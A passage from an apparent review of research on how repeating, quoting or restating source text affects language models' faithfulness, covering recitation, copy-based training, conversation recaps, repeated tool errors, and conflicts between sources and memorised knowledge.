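GPT-4o gained less on two question-answering tasks from RULER. On the harder task, recitation raised accuracy from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000 tokens, from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000, and from 71.2% to 73.2% at 4,000. The gain was about the same at 128,000 tokens as at 4,000, but it should have been much larger at 128,000 if shortening the prompt were the main benefit. However, finding the evidence may also become harder as the text grows, which would offset the benefit of removing more text.

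The method depends on the model finding the evidence. Du and colleagues left the open models out of the RULER results because retrieval failures made them score lower with the method than when they answered directly. In the mathematics test, the evidence was one block at the start of the prompt, surrounded by essays on other subjects, so it was easier to pick out than a lease in a file of similar leases would be.

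*A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studied a related form of selection, in which a model judges the relevance of retrieved passages before answering. When the distractors came from other questions, these judgments raised the share of real evidence among the selected passages from under half to about three quarters. Passages written to support a plausible wrong answer were harder to filter out, but selection still improved the answers. A single relevance judgment did at least as well as methods that used more compute to sample several.

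Prompting alone may not be enough to help a model cope with distractors. In Lee and colleagues' tests with hard distractors, prompting raised Qwen3-4B's average score only slightly, from 24.6 to 25.0. Training that rewarded correct answers raised it to 31.5, and adding a reward for identifying the helpful information in the prompt raised it to 33.4. Most of the improvement came from rewarding correct answers, so explicitly identifying the helpful information played a fairly small role.

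### Training a model to copy from the source

An answer can also consist largely of quotations. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, started from a pattern in RAGTruth, where models that copied more from the source tended to make fewer unsupported statements. They measure copying in two ways:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_f |f|, \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_f |f|^2,$$

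where $|A|$ is the length of the answer and each $|f|$ is the length of a copied fragment. Suppose eight words of a ten-word answer come from the source. The first measure, coverage, is 0.8 whether the eight words are scattered or together. The second, density, is 0.8 for eight separate words and 6.4 for one unbroken run, so it rewards real quotation over shared vocabulary.

The researchers wrote three kinds of prompt. The first has the model select and order relevant sentences without rewriting them. The second also lets it add short linking phrases. In the third, one model writes an answer and another reviews it for copying, faithfulness, relevance and fluency, until the answer reaches a set score.

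Llama 3.1-8B's faithfulness averaged 77.4 out of 100 across two automatic checkers and three datasets with an ordinary request for citations. The average was 91.4 with ordered quotations, 82.0 with linking phrases and 88.7 with the review loop. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 similarly scored 74.6 with citations and 91.0 with ordered quotations. Quotations alone tended to read less smoothly, and the review loop was a better compromise between faithfulness and smoothness.

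These high scores are almost guaranteed, because a checker that tests whether the source supports a sentence will nearly always accept a sentence copied from it. Suppose a model answers Ana by quoting only "The rent rises by a tenth in March". Every word comes from the lease, but the answer leads her to pay 990 euros. The researchers also measured how closely answers matched the question's topic, but a quotation can be on topic and still leave out the exception.

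A second stage trains the model to copy without special prompts. For each of 365 question-source pairs, the researchers collected six answers, three from ordinary prompts and three from the copying prompts. They filtered the answers by faithfulness, copying, relevance and fluency, then had a language model compare the remaining ones for distortions and false causal claims.

Where the correct answer was known, they attached it to the best copying response and attached wrong answers to the other two. This taught the model both to quote the text and to draw the right conclusion from it. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones. Each question yielded about five such pairs.

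The main test was FaithEval, whose sources contain deliberately false statements, so accuracy means agreement with the source. The trained Llama-3-8B scored 92.8%, compared with 80.2% for the strongest competing method, which had used 18,000 training examples. The lead was 24.5 points on Llama 3.1-8B.

The comparison favours the new method because 241 of its 365 training questions came from FaithEval, although the researchers removed those questions from the test. The ConFiQA results are better evidence that the training carries over to other material. The trained Llama-3-8B scored between 80.9% and 86.8% on ConFiQA's three sets of false sources, higher than every method not trained on that dataset. With true sources, average accuracy across three models also rose, from 90.3% to 95.7%.

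Long and colleagues' analysis suggests that the trained models relied less on memorised answers but processed the source much as before. This is useful when the source is reliable, but the researchers warn that models trained this way can also reproduce errors and biases from a bad source.

### Models that restate the question unprompted

Reasoning models often restate the question without any such training. In *Echoes as Anchors* (ICLR 2026), Hao, Li and colleagues used a small classifier to detect a restated question at the start of the reasoning on GSM8K. It found one in 71% to 86% of the outputs of three open models. As in Xu and colleagues' arithmetic problems, restating the question also restates the facts.

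DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B correctly answered 63.8% of the problems where it restated the question and 57.2% of those where it did not. The researchers did not match the two groups of problems for difficulty, so a difference in difficulty could explain the gap.

A more direct test began with reasoning that had led to a wrong answer and contained no restatement. Hao and colleagues cut it off halfway and let the model continue, either directly or after the words "now I need to look back at the question again:". The share of correct answers was:

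| Model | Continued directly | Continued after the added words |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15.9% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 10.6% | 10.6% |

The words helped the two reasoning models but not the base model, which had no reasoning training. The comparison had no control phrase of similar length, such as an instruction to check the arithmetic, so the improvement might have come from interrupting a bad line of reasoning rather than from the restatement itself. It also used only failed attempts, so it doesn't show whether a restatement would spoil some correct ones.

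Training on restatements gave mixed results. The researchers trained models on two versions of the same worked solutions, only one of which opened by restating the question. On GSM8K, restatements raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score from 90.8% to 94.2% and the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B's from 90.3% to 93.1%. But they lowered the DeepSeek model's score from 80.5% to 78.2% under strict marking and made almost no difference under more lenient marking. On MathQA, all three models scored higher with restatements, by 1.9 to 11.8 points.

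Hao and colleagues also measured how much a restatement raised the probability the model gave to the reasoning that followed. The increase was slightly larger when the final answer was wrong (1.29 per token, in natural log units) than when it was right (1.14). They suggest a form of confirmation bias, in which the restatement raises the model's confidence in plausible but mistaken reasoning. The difference is small and only a correlation, but it is a reason not to take a fluent restatement as a sign of a correct answer.

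### Recapping a conversation

Users often give a model information in pieces. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. They tested 15 models on six tasks, including programming, database queries and arithmetic, in more than 200,000 conversations.

The models' performance fell by 39% on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages instead of all at once. When the researchers listed the same pieces in a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording the instruction as pieces explains little of the loss.

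In one problem, the model must calculate how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. If the simulated user mentions the melting last, a model that answers before then will get three hours. Laban and Hayashi found that models often attempted full answers too soon and then relied too heavily on those attempts.

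They tried two kinds of recap on four of the tasks. One restated all the pieces in a final turn, and the other repeated all the earlier pieces at every turn. The average scores were:

| Model | Whole instruction | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns | Final recap | Recap every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

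The final recap recovered 44% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o. Recapping at every turn recovered 31% and 18%, respectively. A real system can't easily use the final recap, because it can't predict which turn will be the last. The final recap also gave the model one more attempt at the answer, which may account for some of the recap's advantage.

The final recap put all the information in one message at the end of the prompt, a favourable position, but the model still scored 14 to 18 points lower than when the prompt contained only that information. The prompt still included the earlier conversation, with the model's mistaken answers. Starting a new conversation with a summary of the user's requirements would remove those answers.

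### When the repeated text is a mistake

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied how a recorded mistake affects an agent's next attempt. An agent is a model that acts by calling tools, for example to create a calendar entry. When a call fails, most agent software adds the call and the error message to the prompt and lets the model try again. Gumaan measured the probability that a model would write the same failed call before and after this record was added, using six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

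The record made all six models more likely to repeat the failed call. In simulated office tasks, it multiplied the probability of each token in that call by about 2.8 on average. The failed call's share of the probability among four candidate calls rose from 6% to 54%.

Most of the increase came from the presence of the failed call, whatever the message said about it. Replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement still produced 83% of the effect. Quoting the failed call in the error message roughly doubled the probability that the model would repeat the whole call. A longer message that named the right argument made no measurable difference, and neither did an instruction not to repeat failed calls. One would expect this pattern from induction heads.

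Gumaan then replaced the call with a description of the failure, such as a note that an attempt to create an event had failed because of a badly formatted argument. This removed 76% of the effect on average. When the model always chose the most probable token, exact repeats fell from 19% to almost none. A bare note that the first attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the call's exact wording.

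The benefit was less clear when an agent ran freely. In 24 tasks with Qwen2.5-0.5B, 31% of failed calls exactly repeated earlier failures under the standard arrangement, compared with 16% with descriptions. This difference could be due to chance. Task success was 42% under the standard arrangement and 33% with descriptions. Deleting the failed call entirely raised the share of repeats to 80%, because the model was given the same context again and, with no randomness in its choices, made the same mistake.

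The effect was weaker in the larger model of each family, and no model tested had more than 1.7 billion parameters. The effect may be much smaller in the models that companies now use as agents. With small models, it is better to describe an error without quoting it. In Ana's file, a note that the earlier calculation overlooked the age exemption would be safer than one that repeats the figure of 990 euros.

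### When a restatement is wrong

A restatement can change the source's meaning, or quote it accurately but leave out something important. The effect of either error depends on whether the model still has the original.

If the lease is still in the context, the model can attend to it as well as to the faulty summary while writing the answer, so it has a chance to correct the mistake. But the summary is closer to the answer and adds another copy of the wrong claim. The conversations in Laban and Hayashi's study and the failed calls in Gumaan's both suggest that models give too much weight to their own earlier mistakes, although neither study planted errors in a summary of a document.

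With Du and colleagues' method, the second prompt contains only the recitation, so the model cannot recover a clause that it left out. Suppose it recites all the necessary evidence in a share $q$ of cases, answers a share $s$ of those correctly, and fails in every other case. Reciting then beats a direct answer with accuracy $b$ only if

$$qs > b, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{b}{s}.$$

For Mistral with 26,250 tokens of filler, $b$ was 35.5%. If we estimate $s$ as 76.2%, its score from reciting without filler, then recitation improves accuracy when the model finds all the evidence at least 47% of the time. On the easier RULER task, GPT-4o answered 87.8% of the questions directly at 64,000 tokens. If we estimate $s$ as 92.2%, its score from reciting at 4,000 tokens, the threshold is about 95%. When a model already handles a long prompt well, reciting can raise its accuracy only slightly,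 and omitting evidence can lower it more than it would for a model that handles the prompt poorly.

Exact quotations are easier to check than summaries. A program can search the lease for the quoted words and reject any quotation that does not appear there. The search would catch an altered figure but not an omitted exemption, because an accurate quotation of the March clause would still pass.

### Repeating the document or quoting from it

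Repeating the whole source leaves nothing out and doesn't require the model to decide what is relevant, but quoting adds much less text. With a 10,000-token source and a 200-token quotation, the number of token pairs is about 50 million for one copy of the source, 200 million for two copies, and 52 million for one copy plus the quotation.

These figures overstate the difference in waiting time, because a model can process the tokens of a second copy in parallel but has to write a quotation one token at a time. For a 300-token source, adding a second copy may be quicker than having the model quote the relevant half. Du and colleagues' method adds a second request, although the prompt for that request is short.

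| | Full second copy | Quotation with the source still present | Quotation in a new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text added | the whole prompt again | a short passage | a short passage, then a new short prompt |
| Irrelevant text | appears twice | appears once | mostly gone, if the selection is good |
| Effect of an omission | none, since nothing is left out | the model can still use the source | the model cannot recover the missing text |
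| Effect of a misquotation | none | competes with the correct text | replaces the correct text |

These experiments do not compare the three arrangements on the same documents, so the choice between them rests on results from different tasks. A second copy is reasonable for a short document in which most of the text matters, such as Ana's three clauses. For a long file with a few relevant passages, quoting them adds less text and can put them next to the answer. It is safer to keep the source in the prompt too, unless the file is so long, or contains so much misleading text, that the model can't use it directly.

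A prompt can also reduce the risk of omission by asking for every clause that could change Ana's rent, including exceptions. If it asks only for the clause that sets the rent, the model may quote the increase and leave out the exemption.

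## Experiments in which the source contradicts what the model remembers

The most direct test of faithfulness is a knowledge conflict, in which the source contradicts what the model remembers. If a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for Poland's capital, a model that relies on memory will answer Warsaw. An answer of London shows that the model followed the prompt, because better recall would never produce that answer.

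The planted statement is nearly always false, so in these experiments a gain in faithfulness is usually also a loss of accuracy.

### Exact copies compared with paraphrases

Li and colleagues compared exact copies with paraphrases in six models. They used questions from Natural Questions, which mostly covers well-known subjects, and PopQA, which includes many obscure ones. Each prompt contained a sentence that contradicted the model's memorised answer, presented once, as two or three exact copies, or with one or two paraphrases. The model then chose between its memorised answer, the answer given in the prompt and "uncertain".

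The researchers also checked whether strong memories are harder to override. Their memory-strength score falls below its maximum of 0 when a model answers the seven wordings of a question inconsistently. Llama 2-7B, for example, named Mark Lowry as the singer of "Mary Did You Know?" for some wordings and Brandy Clark for another. If six answers name Lowry and one names Clark, the score is

$$S = \frac{6}{7}\ln\frac{6}{7} + \frac{1}{7}\ln\frac{1}{7} \approx -0.41.$$

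The analysis divides questions into four groups by memory strength. The strongest group runs from −0.25 to 0, so one differing answer excludes a question from it. For all six models and both sets of questions, the share of memorised answers rose with memory strength.

On Natural Questions, the percentages of memorised answers were:

| Model | One statement | Two copies | Three copies | Statement and one paraphrase | Statement and two paraphrases |
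|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50.0 | 20.2 | 17.3 | 19.0 | 11.3 |
| ChatGPT | 19.5 | 19.1 | 22.1 | 15.3 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 26.4 | 16.9 | 11.8 | 13.2 | 9.4 |
| Llama 2-7B | 7.2 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama 2-70B | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

For GPT-4, one extra sentence produced most of the drop in memorised answers, and a copy worked about as well as a paraphrase. With two extra sentences, paraphrases worked clearly better than copies. Exact copies did not help ChatGPT, but two paraphrases halved its share of memorised answers.

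Claude 3.5 rarely gave a memorised answer in any condition. It chose "uncertain" 41.6% of the time with one statement, 11.5% with three copies, and 6.7% with two paraphrases. Repetition mostly shifted its answers from "uncertain" to agreement with the statement, even though the uncertainty was justified.

Adding detail helped less than adding a second copy. In one version, two sentences gave the planted answer with other details, such as the title and release date of a first episode, and GPT-4's share of memorised answers fell only from 48.8% to 44.6%. The large drop with a second copy therefore did not come from the extra length alone.

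The order of the answer options had a large effect on one model. The memorised answer always came first in the main tests, but when Li and colleagues put the planted answer first, Llama 2-7B's share of memorised answers on PopQA rose from 0.4% to 59.4%. Its near-perfect faithfulness in the main test therefore largely reflected a preference for the second option. GPT-4's share on Natural Questions barely changed. With the planted answer first, two paraphrases still reduced memorised answers in every model, but the researchers did not test exact copies in that order.

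All six models date from 2023 or 2024, so the percentages say little about current ones.

### A second copy in the Pythia models

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (September 2026) tested 31 open models with false statements about capital cities, each followed by a question about the same country. To measure the effect of repeating a statement, they compared the probability that a model gave to the planted city with the probability it gave to the real capital. They measured this only in the seven Pythia models, which were released in 2023, three years before the study.

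With one copy of the statement, the percentage of cases in which each model preferred the planted city was:

| Parameters | 160M | 410M | 1B | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted city preferred | 96 | 89 | 84 | 47 | 29 | 54 | 51 |

One extra copy brought every model to between 85% and 97%, and four or eight copies added little more. The 2.8-billion-parameter model gained at least 56 points, while the smallest had almost no room to improve.

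Without a planted statement, the models with at least 1.4 billion parameters could name most capitals. The smaller models had less remembered knowledge for the source to override, so their high starting scores do not mean that they used the source better.

Some of the models also seem to have copied the city's name regardless of what the sentence said about it. When the statement became "The capital of Poland is not London", the 1-billion-parameter model still preferred the planted city in 68% of cases, and the smallest model preferred it about as often as before. The 12-billion-parameter model's share fell from 51% to 9%. An answer of London therefore shows that the prompt influenced the model, but not that the model used the sentence's meaning. Fouilhé and colleagues did not repeat the negated statement. Repeating it would have helped to separate the effects of following a claim and copying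 a name that appears twice.

### Unrelated text and changes of wording

Unrelated text could shift the results as much as a second copy of the statement. With 128 tokens about plant cells between the statement and the question, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model gave the planted answer 93% of the time, up from 29%. When the same text came before the statement, the model gave the planted answer only 41% of the time. A preference for recent text does not easily explain this difference, because the statement was right next to the question in the second case.

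The content of the inserted text mattered too. True statements about other countries' capitals, placed between the false statement and the question, lowered the share of planted answers in three of the four larger Pythia models, so the gain from a second copy can't come simply from having more sentences of the same form. In other model families, the passage about plant cells lowered the share by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 in a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model, but raised it by 23 in another Ministral model.

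The wording of the prompt had an even larger effect. Qwen3-14B never preferred the memorised capital when the prompt was phrased as a question. When the prompt ended with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it preferred the memorised capital in 95% of cases. "Of course" hints at common knowledge, which may make Warsaw the more natural continuation. But the model also preferred the memorised capital in 71% of cases with the neutral "The capital of Poland is".

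These prompts were plain text for the model to continue, without the chat format used in finished assistants, so the exact figures may not apply to a chatbot. They still show that a comparison of one copy of the source with two needs to be repeated with several wordings, because a result from one wording could disappear with another.

Supporting the false claim with a fluent passage had a more consistent effect. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single sentence with about 120 tokens elaborating on the claim, all 31 models followed the source more often, with a median gain of 19 points.

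### How much room newer models leave for repetition

A second copy can help only if a model does not already follow the first. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five newer models 450 questions from PopQA, each with one sentence that asserted a different answer from the correct one. There were no repeated copies, but the results show how much a copy could add. The percentages of answers that followed the sentence were:

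| Model | Sentence and question only | After the model had answered from memory | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

When the prompt contains only a sentence and a question, repetition could raise the three commercial models' scores by at most about two points. These models followed the sentence at least 97% of the time even for the most popular third of the subjects, so lack of knowledge does not explain why they followed it. Llama 4 Maverick followed it for only 72% of the questions in that group, so a second copy of the sentence might still make a difference there.

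There was more room for improvement when the model had already answered from memory in an earlier turn. The next message said that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question. GPT-5.5 then followed the sentence 84% of the time, and 71% of the time for the most popular subjects. When a single message told GPT-5.5 what it had answered before, it followed the sentence 98% of the time. The model may therefore give extra weight to its own earlier turn, as in Laban and Hayashi's conversations. But only the longer conversation mentioned a disagreement, and that wording could also have made the model more cautious.

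The instructions had by far the largest effect. On a subset of 100 questions, all five models followed the sentence when told to use only the document. When told that the document might contain errors and to use their own knowledge, the three commercial models followed the sentence no more than 12% of the time. For a user who wants a faithful answer from one of these models, telling it to use only the document is a better first step than adding a second copy.

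Jeripity Venkata also offers an explanation for why earlier studies disagreed about how readily models follow a source. In one study, models kept their memorised answers about 47% of the time, while in another they followed the source about 96% of the time. The first study swapped a name inside an existing passage, which left details that still fitted the old name. The second used passages written to support the new answer. This suggests that models can be affected by whether the rest of a source agrees with its central claim. If it doesn't, repeating the source also repeats the inconsistencies.

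### Why a paraphrase may work better than a copy

Li and colleagues did not test why paraphrases worked better, but there are at least three plausible explanations.

If a model misreads the original wording, a paraphrase may help more than an exact copy because the new wording may be clearer. In one example, the source credited Michigan State University with the most Big Ten football championships, 36 in all. The model quoted this correctly but then chose the option that named Ohio State. Both options mentioned 36 titles, so the model may have matched the number and missed the university.

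A paraphrase may also happen to resemble the correct option more closely. The options in this experiment were full sentences, so each new wording added another chance of overlap with the planted one. This explanation is consistent with Olsson and colleagues' proposal that induction heads complete approximate patterns. The effect would then be specific to the multiple-choice format, and might disappear if the model had to write its own answer.

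The third possibility is a form of repetition bias in which a model treats paraphrases as agreement between several writers. Three differently worded sentences could come from three people, whereas an exact copy looks like a duplicate.

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found a pattern that fits this last explanation. The study gave models controversial yes-or-no questions and web documents that opposed their initial answers. On a sample of 200 questions, four models changed their answers 6 to 12 percentage points more often with added paraphrases of a single document than with added distinct documents. Llama 3.1-70B, for example, changed its answer in 69.8% of cases with paraphrases and 62.9% with distinct documents.

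However, the comparison may favour paraphrases. A researcher can generate as many paraphrases as needed, but the dataset averages fewer than five documents on each side of a question, so the distinct documents may have run out first. When Llama received only one or two documents, distinct ones worked better than paraphrases. Naphade also did not include exact copies, so the experiment can't show whether paraphrases work better than exact copies.

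The newest models may treat exact copies and paraphrases alike. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, asked models to estimate a probability from reports with stated reliabilities. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol responded to both kinds of repetition in almost the same way. But the task involved no memorised answers, so it is only indirect evidence about the Poland test.

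A simple experiment could help separate these explanations by labelling the paraphrases as rewordings of one statement. The label should reduce the paraphrases' advantage if models mistake them for independent agreement, but make little difference if they aid understanding. The distinction matters because better understanding would make answers more faithful to both true and false sources, while mistaken agreement would lead models to give a claim more weight than the evidence supports.

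### The objection that these tests reward false beliefs

A model gets full marks in the Poland test for answering that the capital is London. One might object that a good assistant should answer Warsaw.

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 clinical questions and the trial reports that answered them, then replaced the treatment with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an ordinary object such as a SIM card, or a toxic substance. The nine models they tested mostly accepted the altered evidence. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, replacing the real treatment raised each model's average share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points.

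The questions began with words such as "Given these studies", so a model that reported the trials' result was answering the question as posed. The answers lacked a warning. An answer could state the benefit reported in the trials and add that a SIM card is not a medical treatment, so the document probably contains an error. Under the strict definition of faithfulness that Jacovi and colleagues use, this warning would count against the answer because it comes from outside the source, though most users would still want it.

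Repetition within a document may make such errors harder for a model to detect. In a case study, Mo and colleagues replaced a treatment's name with "toaster" and tracked how a model represented the word internally. At first, the representation reflected the household object, but after about six mentions it resembled that of a real treatment. More medical text also preceded each later mention, so repetition alone may not have caused the change.

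Repeating a statement can also change how true a model rates it when the model isn't asked to follow a source. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, gave repeated statements significantly higher truth ratings. The 2026 study tested several models and found that the effect varied between them.

The Poland test cannot distinguish a model that follows sources sensibly from one that accepts anything. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) addressed this by also including cases in which the source was right and the model's memory was wrong. In those cases, GPT-4o adopted the source's answer 90.3% of the time and Claude Opus 90.1%. When the source was wrong and memory was right, GPT-4o adopted the error 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. A test with only false sources would rate GPT-4o as more faithful, but Claude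 Opus was much better at telling which answer to trust.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Fouilhé and colleagues made this comparison with repeated sources. Repeating a source might help it override a model's mistaken memory, but it might equally help an error in the source override a correct one. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) similarly warn in *Task Matters* that reiterating a source can be harmful in tasks where the model should rely on its own knowledge.

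Whether a model should follow the source depends on what the source is and what the user has asked for. A summary or translation should keep the document's claims even if they are wrong, though it may flag them. The model should usually follow a private document on the matters that document covers. If Ana's lease requires 60 days' notice, the model should tell her 60, even if it learned in training that 30 is common. It should also follow a source that is reliable and newer than its training data, such as a report that Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 World Cup final.

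Following the source is riskier when the user wants to know what is true and the text comes from an unknown website, or when a mistake could cause harm. If a page gives ten times the normal dose of a medicine, the model should flag the discrepancy, but pasting the page in twice could make the model more likely to repeat the error.

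## Experiments in which repeated sources contradict other sources

Documents in the same prompt can contradict each other. If Ana's lease lists her April rent as 900 euros and an agent's note lists it as 990, an answer that gives only one figure matches one document and contradicts the other. A fully faithful answer would give both figures and say which document each came from, and might add that a signed lease normally outweighs a note. Adding more copies of the note to the prompt should not change that answer.

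### Three incompatible statements in one text

In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfalı and Östling (2025) hid three incompatible statements in about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. In one version, the statements gave three different names for the capital of Xaltruvia, an invented country (Dralveth, Fyrundell and Zequarith). No model could know the answer from training, and nothing in the text made one name more credible than another. Each statement appeared one, two or five times. The researchers also varied the order and placement of the statements, the subject of the question, and whether the surrounding text was on a related topic.

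For eight open models, the name with the highest probability counted as the model's choice, and an odds ratio measured the effect of repetition. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and an odds ratio is the factor by which a change multiplies those odds. For example, if all three names are equally likely, each has a probability of one third and odds of 0.5. An odds ratio of 4 would raise a name's odds to 2, which is a probability of two thirds.

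If a model chose names in proportion to how often they appeared, its odds ratio would be 2 for two copies and 5 for five. The measured ratios were mostly higher. The last column converts the ratio for five copies into a probability, assuming that the three names would otherwise be equally likely:

| Model | Two copies | Five copies | Probability of choosing the name with five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
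| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.86 | 21.19 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.04 | 5.64 | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10.48 | 8.00 | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.83 | 25.89 | 93% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.33 | 7.66 | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.79 | 12.29 | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.42 | 63.05 | 97% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.63 | 2.34 | 54% |

These ratios show how often the repeated name was the most probable, but not by how much. A model that always gave the repeated name a probability of 40% and the others 30% each would count as choosing it every time. The ratios also apply to only one layout, with all the statements together at the start of an unrelated text. For Llama-3.1-8B, spreading the statements evenly through the text reduced the ratio for five copies from 63 to about 20.

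The low ratio for Llama-3.3-70B is weak evidence that larger models resist repetition. When the models wrote out their answers, its ratio for five copies was 138.5, among the highest. That analysis included only answers that gave a single name. On average, a model's written answer matched its most probable name in only 68% of cases, so the ranking of models depends heavily on the method.

More copies did not always have a larger effect. For Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, the ratio was lower with five copies than with two. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found a similar decline when it inserted a wrong answer into the prompt. A single line with the wrong answer and no speaker had a larger effect than the same answer from one named speaker (91.6% against 51.3%), but adding identical lines weakened the effect. The study suggests that one line looks like a concise hint, while many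 identical lines start to look like interference.

Most real conflicts don't involve invented names, so Kurfalı and Östling also ran a version about the winner of the 2025 Eurovision Song Contest, with France, Sweden and Italy as the candidates. With five copies, the ratios ranged from about 10 to 56 across the four models they tested.

For OpenAI's models, the researchers could analyze only written answers. GPT-4o-mini had a ratio of 35.4 for two copies and 28.4 for five. For GPT-4.1-nano, the ratios were 1.5 and 10.0. The 1.5 is not statistically distinguishable from no effect, but it too applies to a single layout. In the other six layouts, the effect of two copies was about three to seven times as large. The paper also gives a value of 8.6 for what appears to be the same condition, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

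By contrast, the larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently noticed the contradiction in a preliminary test with 50 texts and usually refused to choose one name. The researchers did not test them further, partly because of cost, so there are no odds ratios for them.

### How often models mention the disagreement

Across the eight open models and the two small OpenAI models, 82.6% of written answers gave just one name, 14.2% mentioned more than one, and 3.1% declined to answer or expressed uncertainty. Gemma-2-9B gave just one name in 98.2% of its answers. Llama-3.3-70B mentioned more than one in 30.7%, the highest share.

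In *Conflict Blindness*, Kurfalı and Östling distinguish this failure from hallucination, in which nothing in the text supports the answer. Here, part of the text supports the answer, but the model leaves out the part that contradicts it. The error is hard to catch because a checker that looks for one supporting passage would approve any of the three capitals.

*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, April 2026), a follow-up, tested newer models, including GPT-5.2. Östling and Kurfalı inserted two conflicting statements into collections of news articles. For example, one article named John Delcroft as the original singer of Cinderfax, an invented band, and another named John Ashwren. Each collection had articles in one or two of five languages and contained about 1,000 to 25,000 words.

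When collections mixed two languages, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 0 of 2,400 answers if the collection was 1,000 words long and in 13 of 2,400 if it was 25,000 words long. The other 11 models each gave both names in at most 23 of 2,400 answers at either length.

Much of this is due to the prompt, which told the models to answer with only the full name. When that instruction was removed, the number of GPT-5.2's answers that gave both names rose from 2 to 1,113 out of 3,000 for the shortest collections, including those in one language. A user who asks for a bare answer may therefore miss a warning that the model would otherwise give. But even without the instruction, GPT-5.2 left out the disagreement in 63% of cases, although it had only 1,000 words to process.

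These tests used the lowest reasoning setting. Östling and Kurfalı cite other research in which leading models found about 60% of planted contradictions when they reasoned at length and were prompted to look for inconsistencies. The follow-up also did not vary repetition, so it does not show whether GPT-5.2 favours a claim that appears more often.

### Separating a majority from a copy

The statements about Xaltruvia had no named authors, so a reader could take five copies as five people who agree or as one person's statement pasted five times. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) separated these possibilities by attaching a source to each claim.

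Each of 13 open models received two tables of facts about an invented person, place or product. The tables differed in one entry. In one example, the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as 14 August 1987, and a social media user gives it as 15 October 1986. The model chooses between the dates.

To measure how much the labels matter, the researchers first showed the tables without sources and then with them. The preference for the source of answer A is

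$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C),$$

where $P$ is the probability the model gives to the answer, $C$ is the prompt without labels and $C'$ is the prompt with them. Suppose a model tends to favour whichever table comes first. Without labels, it gives the registry's date a probability of 60% when the registry's table is first and 40% when it is second. With labels, the figures are 72% and 52%. The preference for the registry is 12 percentage points in both orders, because the subtraction removes the effect of position.

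All 13 models preferred information with a source to information without one. Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media users.

The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways, while the government table still appeared once. The shift is the average change in source preference, in percentage points, compared with one social media table against one government table:

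| Condition | Copies of the social media table | Users named | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| Two users named above one table | 1 | 2 | 6.2 |
| One user, with the table shown twice | 2 | 1 | 30.0 |

Every model preferred the social media answer once two users supported it in separate tables. Nearly all of this shift came from the second copy of the table rather than the second person. Replacing the second user's name with the first user's removed the majority but reduced the shift by only 3.9 points. Merging the tables kept both users but removed the copy, which reduced the shift by 27.7 points.

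The figure of 6.2 may be low partly because a second username in a heading is easy to overlook. This can't explain the shift of 30.0, which occurred without a second user.

Most models also preferred an unattributed table that appeared twice to an attributed table that appeared once. Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither table had a source, so attribution still had some influence.

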